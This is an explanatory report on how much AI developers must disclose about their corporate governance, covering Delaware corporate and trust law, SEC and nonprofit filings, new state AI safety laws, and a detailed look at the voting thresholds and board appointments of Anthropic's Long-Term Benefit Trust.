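# How much AI companies disclose about who governs them, and why some of it stays vague

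## Who controls an AI company, and which documents say so?

An AI company's governance rules determine who picks its directors, whose interests those directors must weigh, and who can change the rules. In most companies, stockholders have the final say on all three. Some leading AI developers have added another body. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the company that runs OpenAI's business. Whether such a body could hold a company to its stated mission depends on details such as the size of a vote or a right to see a document. Some of these details are in public filings and others are in private contracts. Anthropic kept the agreement behind its trust private from 2023 until late October 2026, when it filed to sell stock to the public.

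### Directors, votes and money

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, incorporate in Delaware and follow its corporate law. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts the business of every corporation under the direction of a board. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, explains that courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet both. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two members of a five-person board can carry a vote when only three attend.

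Stockholders elect the directors. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, elections are held yearly, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason, though they usually need cause if the board has staggered terms. Directors cannot remove a fellow director, a rule that a Delaware court repeated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. They can usually fill a vacancy, however, so a director may serve for months without having been elected by stockholders.

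A company can change much of this in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document it files with the state. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a charter can create classes of stock with full votes, limited votes or none. It can also reserve board seats for one class, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Voting power therefore need not match financial stake. A founder may own a tenth of a company's value but hold most of its votes, and a trust may hold shares that pay nothing and still elect most of the board. Counting board seats can also mislead, because a charter may give one director more votes than another.

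### Legal forms for a mission

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors have wide discretion under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, because any informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

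When Anthropic introduced its trust, it also said that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. A company that wants to hold its board to a mission therefore has to give stock, or at least the votes that come with it, to a person or body charged with protecting that mission.

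The guardian may be a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and may have no such people. Delaware's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, therefore provides for an "enforcer", who is named in the trust's terms or, failing that, appointed by a court. The terms can also give a single person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Because a general rule in the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020) allows the terms of a trust to expand, restrict or eliminate the ordinary law of trusts, someone who reads only the statute learns fairly little about any particular trust.

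A nonprofit may control an AI company by holding enough voting stock to choose its board. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* defines a nonprofit corporation as one that has no stock and whose profits no one has a claim on. Control of the company therefore rests with whoever picks the nonprofit's directors, often the sitting directors themselves. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* compares the way Anthropic's trustees choose their successors to the practice of hospital boards. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote the paper, all advised Anthropic on the trust's design.

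The rules for amending a charter also differ between companies with stock and nonprofits. For a company with stock, the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* generally requires a board resolution, approval by a majority of the voting stock, and a separate vote of any class whose rights the amendment would harm. If the charter requires a supermajority for some action, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority. A nonprofit's board can amend the charter by its own majority vote unless the charter requires someone else's approval, so a majority of the current board may be able to change the mission clause.

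### The layers of documents

The rules on who controls an AI company are spread across layers of documents, and each layer can contain something that isn't in the one above.

| Document | What it can add |
|---|---|
| Charter | Classes of stock, their votes, and the seats each class fills |
| Bylaws | The size of the board, quorums, qualifications for directors, how vacancies are filled |
| Voting agreement | Promises by stockholders to vote for particular people |
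| Investor agreements and side letters | Vetoes over company decisions, access to managers and information |
| Trust agreement | How trustees gain and lose office, what they owe and to whom, how the trust can end |
| Committee charters | Which few directors hold powers that appear to belong to the whole board |
| Minutes | What the board or a committee actually decided |

The charter is public, but Delaware allows most of its provisions to depend on outside facts, including a decision by any person or body, as long as the charter explains how those facts affect the provision. For example, a charter can provide that a class of stock loses its votes when some event occurs, and a reader may have no way of knowing whether it has occurred. A board can also delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, which can consist of a single director.

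The contracts in the middle of the table make it hardest to tell who controls a company. The charter is the only standard document in an American venture-capital financing that goes to a government agency, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. The parties exchange the rest among themselves. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says these include a "management rights letter" that gives an investor access to managers and information. The legal scholar Gabriel Rauterberg wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that corporate statutes tie board seats to voting power, but stockholders can agree by contract how to use that power.

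Fisch (2022), in *Stealth Governance*, objects to putting governance terms in stockholder agreements and would confine them to the charter and bylaws. These agreements can give some stockholders far more control than the charter shows, and people who did not sign them have no general right to see them. The argument for them is that stockholders can change them without a formal charter amendment, and Fisch grants that they are useful for settling investors' economic rights. Fisch cites Rauterberg's estimate that about 55% of companies had a stockholder agreement before going public. The estimate comes from filings by companies that were going public, so it may not hold for those that stay private.

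The company may also be a party to a stockholder agreement. Hiatt (2025), in *Potential Fiduciary Implications Presented by Shareholder Agreements Post-DGCL Section 122(18)*, distinguishes traditional agreements, in which stockholders bind one another, from a "new wave" in which a company makes promises to a favoured stockholder. Companies often use the newer kind to preserve that stockholder's control after new investors have diluted its votes. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) describes one between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, under which the board needed the founder's consent before various actions.

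A lower court struck down much of the Moelis agreement in February 2024 for taking away powers that belong to the board. Delaware's legislature responded within months, and since August 2024 a company may expressly promise a stockholder not to take certain actions, or to seek someone's consent first, as Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* explains. In January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed the ruling because the pension fund that brought the case had waited nine years to sue. The court also reasoned that Moelis could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, according to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. A company can therefore sometimes choose whether to put a veto in its public charter or in a contract.

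Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect the new kind of contract. The statutory list of records open to them leaves out agreements that stockholders sign only among themselves, unless the charter or bylaws incorporate them. The statute gives the public no inspection right.

### An invented company

Suppose that Quillon AI, a fictional company, is a Delaware public benefit corporation with a board of five. Its charter creates Class M stock, which pays nothing and belongs to an independent purpose trust. Class M elects three directors and the common stock elects two. Only a resolution passed by holders of 80% of the common stock can end Class M's voting rights. A journalist orders the charter from the state and reports, correctly as far as the charter goes, that an independent trust controls the board.

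The trust, the founder (who owns 30% of the common stock) and three investors (who together own 52%) also have a private voting agreement. The trust promises to give one of its three seats to a person the founder names, and not to remove that person without the founder's consent. The investors promise to vote their common stock as the founder directs.

With 82% of the votes, the founder now fills both common seats and names a third director through the trust, which makes three of the five seats. That share also exceeds the 80% threshold for ending the trust's votes, so the founder can do so at any time. The charter is still accurate, and the trust still formally elects a majority of the board. Delaware law lets stockholders bind their votes in this way by a signed, written agreement.

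### Eight facts an outsider needs

Quillon's charter answered some obvious questions about who controls the company, so it seemed to settle the matter. A fuller test has eight questions and applies equally to a trust, a foundation or a founder with extra votes.

1. Who elects each director? The answer has to go seat by seat, and it has to include any promise about how the electors will vote.
2. Who can remove a director, and does the remover need a reason?
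3. Who can change these rules, and by what vote? "A supermajority" is not yet an answer. It could be 67% or 90%, and some stock may not count.
4. Who chooses the trustees, or the board of a parent nonprofit?
5. Who can enforce the duties of directors and trustees in court? A duty that no willing person can enforce is close to a statement of intent.
6. What information must directors and trustees receive? They can hardly object to a decision they learn about afterwards.
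7. Which decisions need their consent? A right to advance notice is much weaker than a veto, and company descriptions can blur the two.
8. Who holds each seat now, and who appointed them? A body with the right to fill three seats may so far have filled one.

The Quillon agreement overturns the charter's apparent answers to the first three questions. The charter probably never addressed the fourth, fifth and sixth, and the trust agreement would be the place to look for those answers.

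### Three kinds of ambiguity

An outsider may be unable to answer one of these questions because the company has not published a term that is clear to the parties who agreed to it. Quillon's voting agreement is one example. Another was the size of the supermajority of stockholders that can amend Anthropic's trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues' account of the trust mentions the supermajority but gives no percentage.

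Other terms are public but open-ended. Nobody can deduce from the PBC duty to "balance" whether a board must delay a profitable but risky product. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees can request information that is "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose, and the company can refuse where the effort would be clearly unreasonable. Both sides could disagree in good faith about what those words mean, and insiders may know no better than anyone else until a dispute forces an answer. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, since no drafter can foresee every decision an AI company will face.

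A company can also disclose exactly what a power is without disclosing how it is used. Suppose Quillon ends its voting agreement, and its trust then goes five years without removing a director. The trustees may have watched closely and approved of what they saw, they may never have asked for a document, or they may have threatened a removal in private and got their way. The charter would read the same in each case, and only minutes, correspondence or testimony from people in the room could show which explanation is true.

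## What does the law make AI companies disclose about their governance?

No American law requires every company to publish the eight facts. A private company must file its charter and little else, a nonprofit must show its tax return to anyone who asks, and a company that sells stock to the public must publish most of the documents that govern it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have added rules for AI developers. These rules mostly concern safety procedures, and some of the reports they require go only to a regulator.

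### Private companies

A Delaware company files its charter and any amendments with the state's Division of Corporations, which sells copies to anyone. Special voting rights have to appear in the charter or in a certificate filed alongside it, so anyone who buys these filings can usually find out how many directors each class of stock elects. Bylaws and stockholder contracts stay private, and so do the terms of a purpose trust, because Delaware keeps no public register of such trusts.

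Two other filings show who sits on the board. A Delaware corporation must file an annual report with the state listing its directors' names and addresses, and the public can buy a copy. A private company that raises money under Regulation D, a common exemption from federal registration, must file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days of the first sale. The notice names the company's directors and executive officers, and the SEC posts it online. Neither filing shows who chose a director, and a company can avoid Form D by using a more general exemption for private sales.

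A company may grow without having to disclose more. If it has over $10 million in assets, it must start reporting to the public once a class of its stock has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests for experienced or wealthy investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and a large investment fund usually counts as one holder. An AI developer can therefore raise billions of dollars without having to report publicly.

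A public benefit corporation must also send its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Under the Delaware Code, the statement has to cover the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The public has a right to see the statement only if the charter or bylaws give it that right. The company also doesn't have to use an outside standard or certification unless its charter or bylaws require one.

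The board chooses both the objectives and the standard for measuring progress, and nothing in the list concerns who elects or removes directors. The directors of Quillon, the invented company, could report that they had planned to fund ten safety studies and had funded twelve. That report could satisfy the statute without mentioning the voting agreement that gives the founder control. The part of the code on public benefit corporations sets no penalty for a late or empty statement.

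### What stockholders can inspect

Stockholders can see more than the public, but they have to give a reason. Suppose a former Quillon engineer owns 100 shares and suspects that the founder controls one of the trust's board seats. Under section 220 of the Delaware Code, the engineer must send the company a written demand under oath. The demand must state a purpose related to the engineer's interest as a stockholder and describe in reasonable detail the records sought, which must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the engineer can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

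The records open to inspection include the charter, the bylaws, board and committee minutes, and the materials directors received for their decisions. They don't include Quillon's voting agreement, because only stockholders signed it. If the same stockholders had used a voting trust, which transfers shares to a trustee who votes them, the code would have required a copy of the agreement to be available at the company's office, where any stockholder could read it during business hours. Stockholders can therefore keep their arrangement from the others by choosing a voting agreement instead.

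Delaware narrowed stockholders' inspection right in March 2025. The statute had not defined "books and records", and stockholders often asked for informal emails. It now lists formal documents and leaves out emails, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains that the change applies retroactively, except to demands made and lawsuits filed by February 17, 2025.

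A court can still order a company to produce records beyond the list in two situations. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. Otherwise the stockholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are "necessary and essential". A board that keeps very brief minutes may therefore reveal less than a board that keeps none, because once minutes exist the stockholder has to meet the stricter test.

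The company can black out passages unrelated to the stockholder's stated purpose. It can also set reasonable limits on how the stockholder uses or shares the records, so the engineer might confirm the suspicion but be unable to tell a journalist.

Directors have a stronger right. They can examine any corporate record for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and in a dispute the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Trustees do not become directors by choosing them, so they do not gain this right. A trust that holds stock can use the ordinary stockholder's right, but any further access, such as regular briefings or early warning of a new model, must come from the charter or a contract. Those terms are directly relevant to the sixth question, but a private company usually keeps the contract secret.

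### Nonprofits

Most American nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Those with at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets file the full version. A nonprofit has to give a copy of any of its last three returns to anyone who asks, and the IRS publishes returns online. The nonprofit must also make public its application for tax exemption, which normally includes its original charter and any bylaws it had when it applied.

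The return covers several of the eight facts. A nonprofit must name its directors and officers, report their pay, disclose family and business relationships among them, and state how many voting directors are independent. It must also state whether members or others can elect directors, whether anyone outside the board must approve the board's decisions, and whether it significantly changed its governing documents. A separate schedule lists the companies it controls and its share of each.

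The return is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and a nonprofit can get six more months on request, so the names for calendar year 2026 may not appear until November 2027. The nonprofit has to state whether it makes its current bylaws public, but it doesn't have to make them public. The return also doesn't list the directors of a company the nonprofit controls, even when that company builds the AI.

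State registration can fill some of the gap in disclosure. A charity with assets in California generally has to register with the state's attorney general and supply its founding documents, including bylaws. The attorney general's office runs a free online registry of charities' filings. Delaware has no comparable registration for charities that incorporate there. An attorney general can also attach conditions when a nonprofit reorganises, as California's and Delaware's did with OpenAI in October 2025.

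Almost none of these disclosure rules apply to a purpose trust that isn't a charity. It files no Form 990, and its ordinary tax return is confidential. The public has no right to see a list of its trustees, even if the trust has the same power to choose a company's directors as a foundation whose list of board members must be public.

### Companies that sell stock to the public

A company that wants to sell stock to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. It can submit drafts confidentially, but it must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. It must also keep filing reports after the sale.

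| Filing | When | What it must show about governance |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (S-1) | Before the first public sale | Directors, voting rights, holders of more than 5% of a voting class, dealings with insiders, governing documents |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | 60 to 90 days after the financial year, depending on the company's size | Updated risks and an updated list of governing documents |
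| Proxy statement | Before stockholders vote on directors | Nominees, their independence, committees, poor attendance, the board's role in overseeing risk |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Within four business days of the event | Directors who join or leave, changes to the charter or bylaws, voting results, a change in control |

The SEC's rules also cover arrangements that a charter might not show. The company must describe any understanding with another person that led to a director's selection, and name that person. If Quillon went public with its voting agreement in place, it would have to disclose that the founder picks one of the trust's directors. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over material misstatements or omissions in the registration statement.

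Current reports occasionally show how directors use their power. When a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. No equivalent rule covers a trustee who resigns from a trust that owns the company's stock. That resignation must be reported promptly only if another requirement applies, such as the one for a change in control.

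The company attaches copies of its governing documents as exhibits. These always include the charter and bylaws, documents that define stockholders' rights, voting trust agreements, and important contracts outside the ordinary course of business. Anthropic included its trust agreement when it filed in October 2026. A contract only among stockholders is less certain to appear, because the rule on important contracts generally covers those to which the company is a party. People who acquire more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock usually have to file their voting contracts themselves, but those who held the shares before the listing can often use a shorter form that doesn't require the contracts.

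A company can also black out parts of an important contract that it files as an exhibit. Since 2019 it hasn't had to ask the SEC first, as long as the information is immaterial and the company treats it as private. It has to mark each gap, and SEC staff can ask for the full text and challenge the company's judgement. The company can also leave out schedules and attachments that contain nothing material. Readers have to rely on the company and the SEC to judge whether the missing text matters.

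A listed company is "controlled" if a single holder or group, such as a founder or trust, has more than half of the votes for directors. Stock-exchange rules let a controlled company go without a majority of independent directors and without fully independent committees on pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. It must disclose any of these exemptions it uses and file the same public reports with the SEC as any other listed company.

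### The British register

Britain requires much of this from private companies too, and the public can read it for free. Companies House, the national register, publishes each company's articles of association, which are roughly equivalent to an American company's charter and bylaws combined. It also publishes directors' names and the dates they joined or left. Companies must report changes of director within 14 days.

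The register also lists "people with significant control". These include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who has the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. Control through a trust can also count. If Quillon were British, it would have to consider whether its trustees, its founder or both belonged on the register. Giving false information is a crime.

The British register gives shareholdings only in broad bands, such as 50% to 75%, and agreements among shareholders usually stay private. Still, a British company would have to disclose that trustees can appoint most of its board, whereas a private American company's charter might mention only a class of stock and the number of board seats its holders fill.

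The United States has nothing similar for private companies. A 2021 federal law set up a database of the people who own or control them, but the database was never open to the public and the law exempted most large businesses. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

### Laws written for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and by then lawmakers had replaced much of the original bill with language close to California's. Both laws impose their most extensive requirements on a "large frontier developer", meaning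 one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Such a developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the final New York text, lists ten subjects for the framework. One is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and California's law uses the same words. "These processes" are safety procedures such as testing, cybersecurity and incident response. A developer could probably comply by explaining that a safety officer approves each release and reports to the chief executive, without mentioning who elects the board that oversees them both.

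In New York, a developer that describes its board or trust in its framework must comply with that framework, avoid materially false statements about its compliance, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. If Quillon's framework gave the trustees a say over risky releases, the company would have to publish and justify a decision to end that practice. The law therefore gives some force to governance promises that a company chooses to include in its framework, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to leave them out.

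Companies can redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The original New York bill would have let the attorney general read an unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law and can make rules requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

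Some of the most revealing reports won't be made public. California developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York allows 72 hours in most cases. Large developers must also send New York regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The RAISE Act exempts both the incident reports and these summaries from New York's public records law. From 2028 the state will produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

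California's law requires large developers to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, with an exception for anyone accused in a report. The law doesn't require them to share the reports with trustees who sit outside the company.

#### New York's ownership statement

Of these laws, only New York's explicitly requires companies to disclose ownership. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and the state can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. EconoTimes' *New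 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened in November 2026 and is due by January 1, 2027.

It's unclear whether these statements will reveal who controls a company. The act doesn't define what it means to "beneficially own" an "interest". An investor with 6% of the shares plainly belongs on the list, but a trust whose stock elects most of the board and has no economic value may not. The act also doesn't require companies to provide information about voting agreements, although the office can require more than the act does. Once a company is publicly traded, it has to list only owners of 50% or more, so readers have to look for smaller holdings in SEC filings.

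It is also unclear whether the public can see the ownership statements. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the act doesn't expressly require it to publish the names of owners. The act exempts incident reports and risk assessments from the public records law, but the exemption doesn't mention ownership statements. Anyone could therefore request one, though the state might withhold it under a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets.

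#### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a third law on the same model. Developers' duty to make a disclosure to the state begins on January 1, 2027, and their framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent party each year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. An auditor could check whether a safety committee met as the company promised in its framework, but a compliance audit wouldn't ordinarily examine whether an investor had a private say over who sat on the board.

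The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses boards more directly. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to assign responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the company, including oversight by a board, one of its committees or another independent body. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that explains these arrangements. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code does not require developers to disclose who appoints the overseers or who can replace them.

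### The eight facts under each set of rules

The table shows what the public can learn from mandatory American filings, excluding anything a company discloses voluntarily. The first column is for a private PBC with a trust that helps elect its directors, as at Quillon, and the last is for a similar company that has listed its stock.

| Fact | Private PBC | Nonprofit | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
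| 1. Who elects each director | Each class's seats, from the charter; voting promises stay private | Whether members or others elect directors | Each class's seats, and any arrangement behind a director's selection |
| 2. Who can remove a director | Only what the charter provides | Found in bylaws, if a registry or the exemption application includes them | Charter and bylaws are public |
| 3. Who can change the rules | Charter terms only | Charter terms; the tax return reports significant changes | Charter, bylaws and any trust agreement filed as an exhibit |
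| 4. Who chooses the trustees or the parent's board | Nothing required | Tax return shows whether others elect the board | Depends on what the company must describe or file about the trust or parent |
| 5. Who can enforce duties in court | Statute answers for directors; trust terms are private | Mainly the state attorney general | Statute answers for directors; a filed trust agreement may answer for trustees |
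| 6. What information directors and trustees must receive | Directors' inspection right is in the statute; trustees' contractual rights are private | Directors' rights are in state law and perhaps the bylaws | Directors' right is in the statute; trustees' rights appear if the agreement is filed |
| 7. Which decisions need consent | Vetoes in the charter; those in contracts are private | Whether anyone outside the board must approve its decisions | Vetoes in the charter and in filed contracts, subject to redaction |
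| 8. Who holds each seat, and who appointed them | Directors' names yearly; nothing on who appointed them | Directors' names yearly, often months late | Directors' names and selection arrangements, with changes reported in four business days |

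## What could outsiders learn about Anthropic's trust before October 2026?

For three years the public knew that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually elect most of the company's directors, but not how easily stockholders could take that power away. That depended on the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic kept private, and on who held the company's voting stock. Outsiders had two official descriptions of the Trust, copies of the charter from the State of Delaware, and announcements about people joining and leaving.

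### The two descriptions of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic announced that five trustees would hold a new class of stock, Class T, and use it to elect and remove some of the directors. The number they could elect would grow as time passed and the company raised money, and would reach a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic didn't say how much money it had to raise for that number to grow.

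Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity. They would serve one-year terms.

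A month later, Morley and two other lawyers who had designed the arrangement added that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees would choose new trustees themselves, but would first have to consult the directors and the chief executive.

Both descriptions also mentioned a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. The required supermajority would rise over time, but neither description gave a percentage for any stage, so press coverage lacked one too. While the Trust still controlled a single seat, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Trust would get its majority at "an unspecified future date" and that "an unspecified supermajority" could modify it.

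The percentage matters because the Trust is supposed to be able to choose directors whom stockholders might dislike. Trustees who know that a few large investors could abolish their powers may avoid choosing such directors, and then outsiders would never see the failsafe used.

### What the charter showed

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, asked how large the supermajorities were and who held the votes (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). Stein-Perlman also asked about a sentence in the lawyers' account saying that the company and some long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the Trust. Anthropic hadn't announced the director the Trust was due to elect the previous autumn, so Stein-Perlman asked whether the election had happened.

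Some answers became public within days. On May 29 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, to the board. TIME reported at about the same time that the Trust would gain its second seat in July and its third in November. Anthropic's general counsel told the magazine that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars, held no voting shares and wouldn't count towards any supermajority. Kreps's appointment may have been under way long before the post appeared, so its timing is weak evidence that the post prompted it.

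On June 11, Stein-Perlman obtained the charter and its past versions from Delaware, and published the percentages the next day in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To change the charter's provisions on the Trust, stockholders had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which they could do in two ways.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Class by class, with all three groups agreeing | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
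| All votes counted together | 75% | 85% |

Preferred stock is the kind that venture investors usually buy, and Series A was Anthropic's first large funding round. Neither route counts the Trust's own stock or any nonvoting shares. This leaves out Amazon and Google, so they can't vote to weaken the Trust, but it also means a smaller group of other holders can reach the threshold.

The change in November 2025 came from a definition deeper in the charter, which a commenter quoted under a copy of the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The Trust's rights would be complete on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The eight months ended in November 2024, which puts the board's determination in about March 2024. The higher thresholds applied a year after the rights were complete, so stockholders could still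 use the lower ones during the first year in which the Trust was entitled to choose most of the board.

Until November 2025, the first route needed only a bare majority of each group, although Anthropic had written of "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman thought this description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, but acknowledged that it might refer to the Trust Agreement.

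A charter amendment also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that means four directors, so three directors loyal to the Trust could block it. In the summer of 2024, the board had only four members, one of them chosen by the Trust. If the rule counts serving directors, the other three would have been exactly 75% of the board, enough to meet this requirement.

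It wasn't even clear that stockholders could use the charter to disempower the Trust. Stein-Perlman noticed that another provision seemed to protect the Trust's rights for as long as its stock existed, and that only the Trust could choose to convert that stock. He couldn't reconcile this with the amendment rules, and said a corporate law expert should read the charter too. The lawyers had described a single set of amendment processes for the charter, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts, so the percentages in the charter were a reasonable guess at those in the Trust Agreement, but outsiders couldn't check them.

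The charter also entitled the Trust to five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, but admitted not knowing what drawbacks that would have for the company. The mission in the charter also changed over time. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed Anthropic to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with "the long term benefit of humanity".

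### One charter, two possible trusts

Outsiders couldn't tell from the thresholds alone whether the Trust was secure. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have Anthropic's charter with the thresholds that applied from November 2025. At each company, the stockholders other than the trust have 100 votes. The founders hold 40, other common stockholders 5, Series A investors 15, and later investors 40.

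At Alder, one investor has 8 of the Series A votes and two others have 31 of the later investors' votes. These three and the founders want to end the trust's power to elect directors, and everyone else wants to keep it. At Birch, a charity that supports the trust has 9 of the Series A votes and 12 of the later investors' votes. The charity is against the change, and everyone else wants it.

| Group | Votes held | Needed class by class | In favour at Alder | In favour at Birch |
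|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | 75% | 40 (100%) | 40 (100%) |
| Other common stock | 5 | None | 0 | 5 (100%) |
| Series A | 15 | 50% | 8 (53%) | 6 (40%) |
| Later preferred stock | 40 | 75% | 31 (78%) | 28 (70%) |
| All votes | 100 | 85% on the other route | 79 | 79 |

The proposal gets 79 votes at both companies, short of the 85 it would need on the second route. It still passes at Alder, because all three groups reach their class thresholds. Amending Alder's charter would also take 75% of its directors, but if the trust agreement has the same stockholder thresholds and doesn't require the directors' approval, the founders and three investors could end the trust's power on their own. At Birch, the proposal fails on both routes because of a single holder, the charity, and the trustees are safe for as long as the charity keeps its shares.

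They are also safe only while the company doesn't issue too many new ones. If Birch gave new investors another 50 votes, the charity's share would fall from 21% to 14%. If those investors also wanted the change, the proposal would have 129 of 150 votes, or 86%, and would pass by the second route.

Before November 2025, a proposal at either company could have passed with as few as 50 of the 100 votes: 21 from the founders, 8 from Series A and 21 from the later investors. The later thresholds raise that minimum to 68.

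Stein-Perlman tried to find out which kind of company Anthropic was but gave up. Some shares from its third large funding round had votes and others didn't, and no public source showed which investors held the voting shares. The charter also relied on the Voting Agreement, a private contract, for the definition of "Founders", so an outsider couldn't be sure whose shares belonged in the first group or whether a founder who left the company would still count.

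The attempt did make Stein-Perlman less worried. After learning more about Anthropic's investors, Stein-Perlman tentatively judged the thresholds "super reasonable". Stein-Perlman also became less concerned about the enforcement clause after an independent person explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its own rules. That explanation fits the role of the "enforcer" in Delaware's law on purpose trusts. A right to sue trustees for breaking the rules is much narrower than a right to overrule them. But Stein-Perlman hadn't verified the explanation and, without the Trust Agreement, couldn't see which rules a stockholder might accuse the trustees of breaking.

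### The directors

The dates when the Trust could elect directors became public in 2024, so outsiders could compare them with the dates when directors joined.

| Date | What the Trust could do | What happened on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Elect one of five directors | No election announced |
| May 29, 2024 | | Anthropic announces that Kreps has joined and Luke Muehlhauser is leaving |
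| July 2024 | Elect two of five | No new director |
| November 2024 | Elect three of five, a majority | No new director |
| May 28, 2025 | | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins |
| February 13, 2026 | | Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joins |
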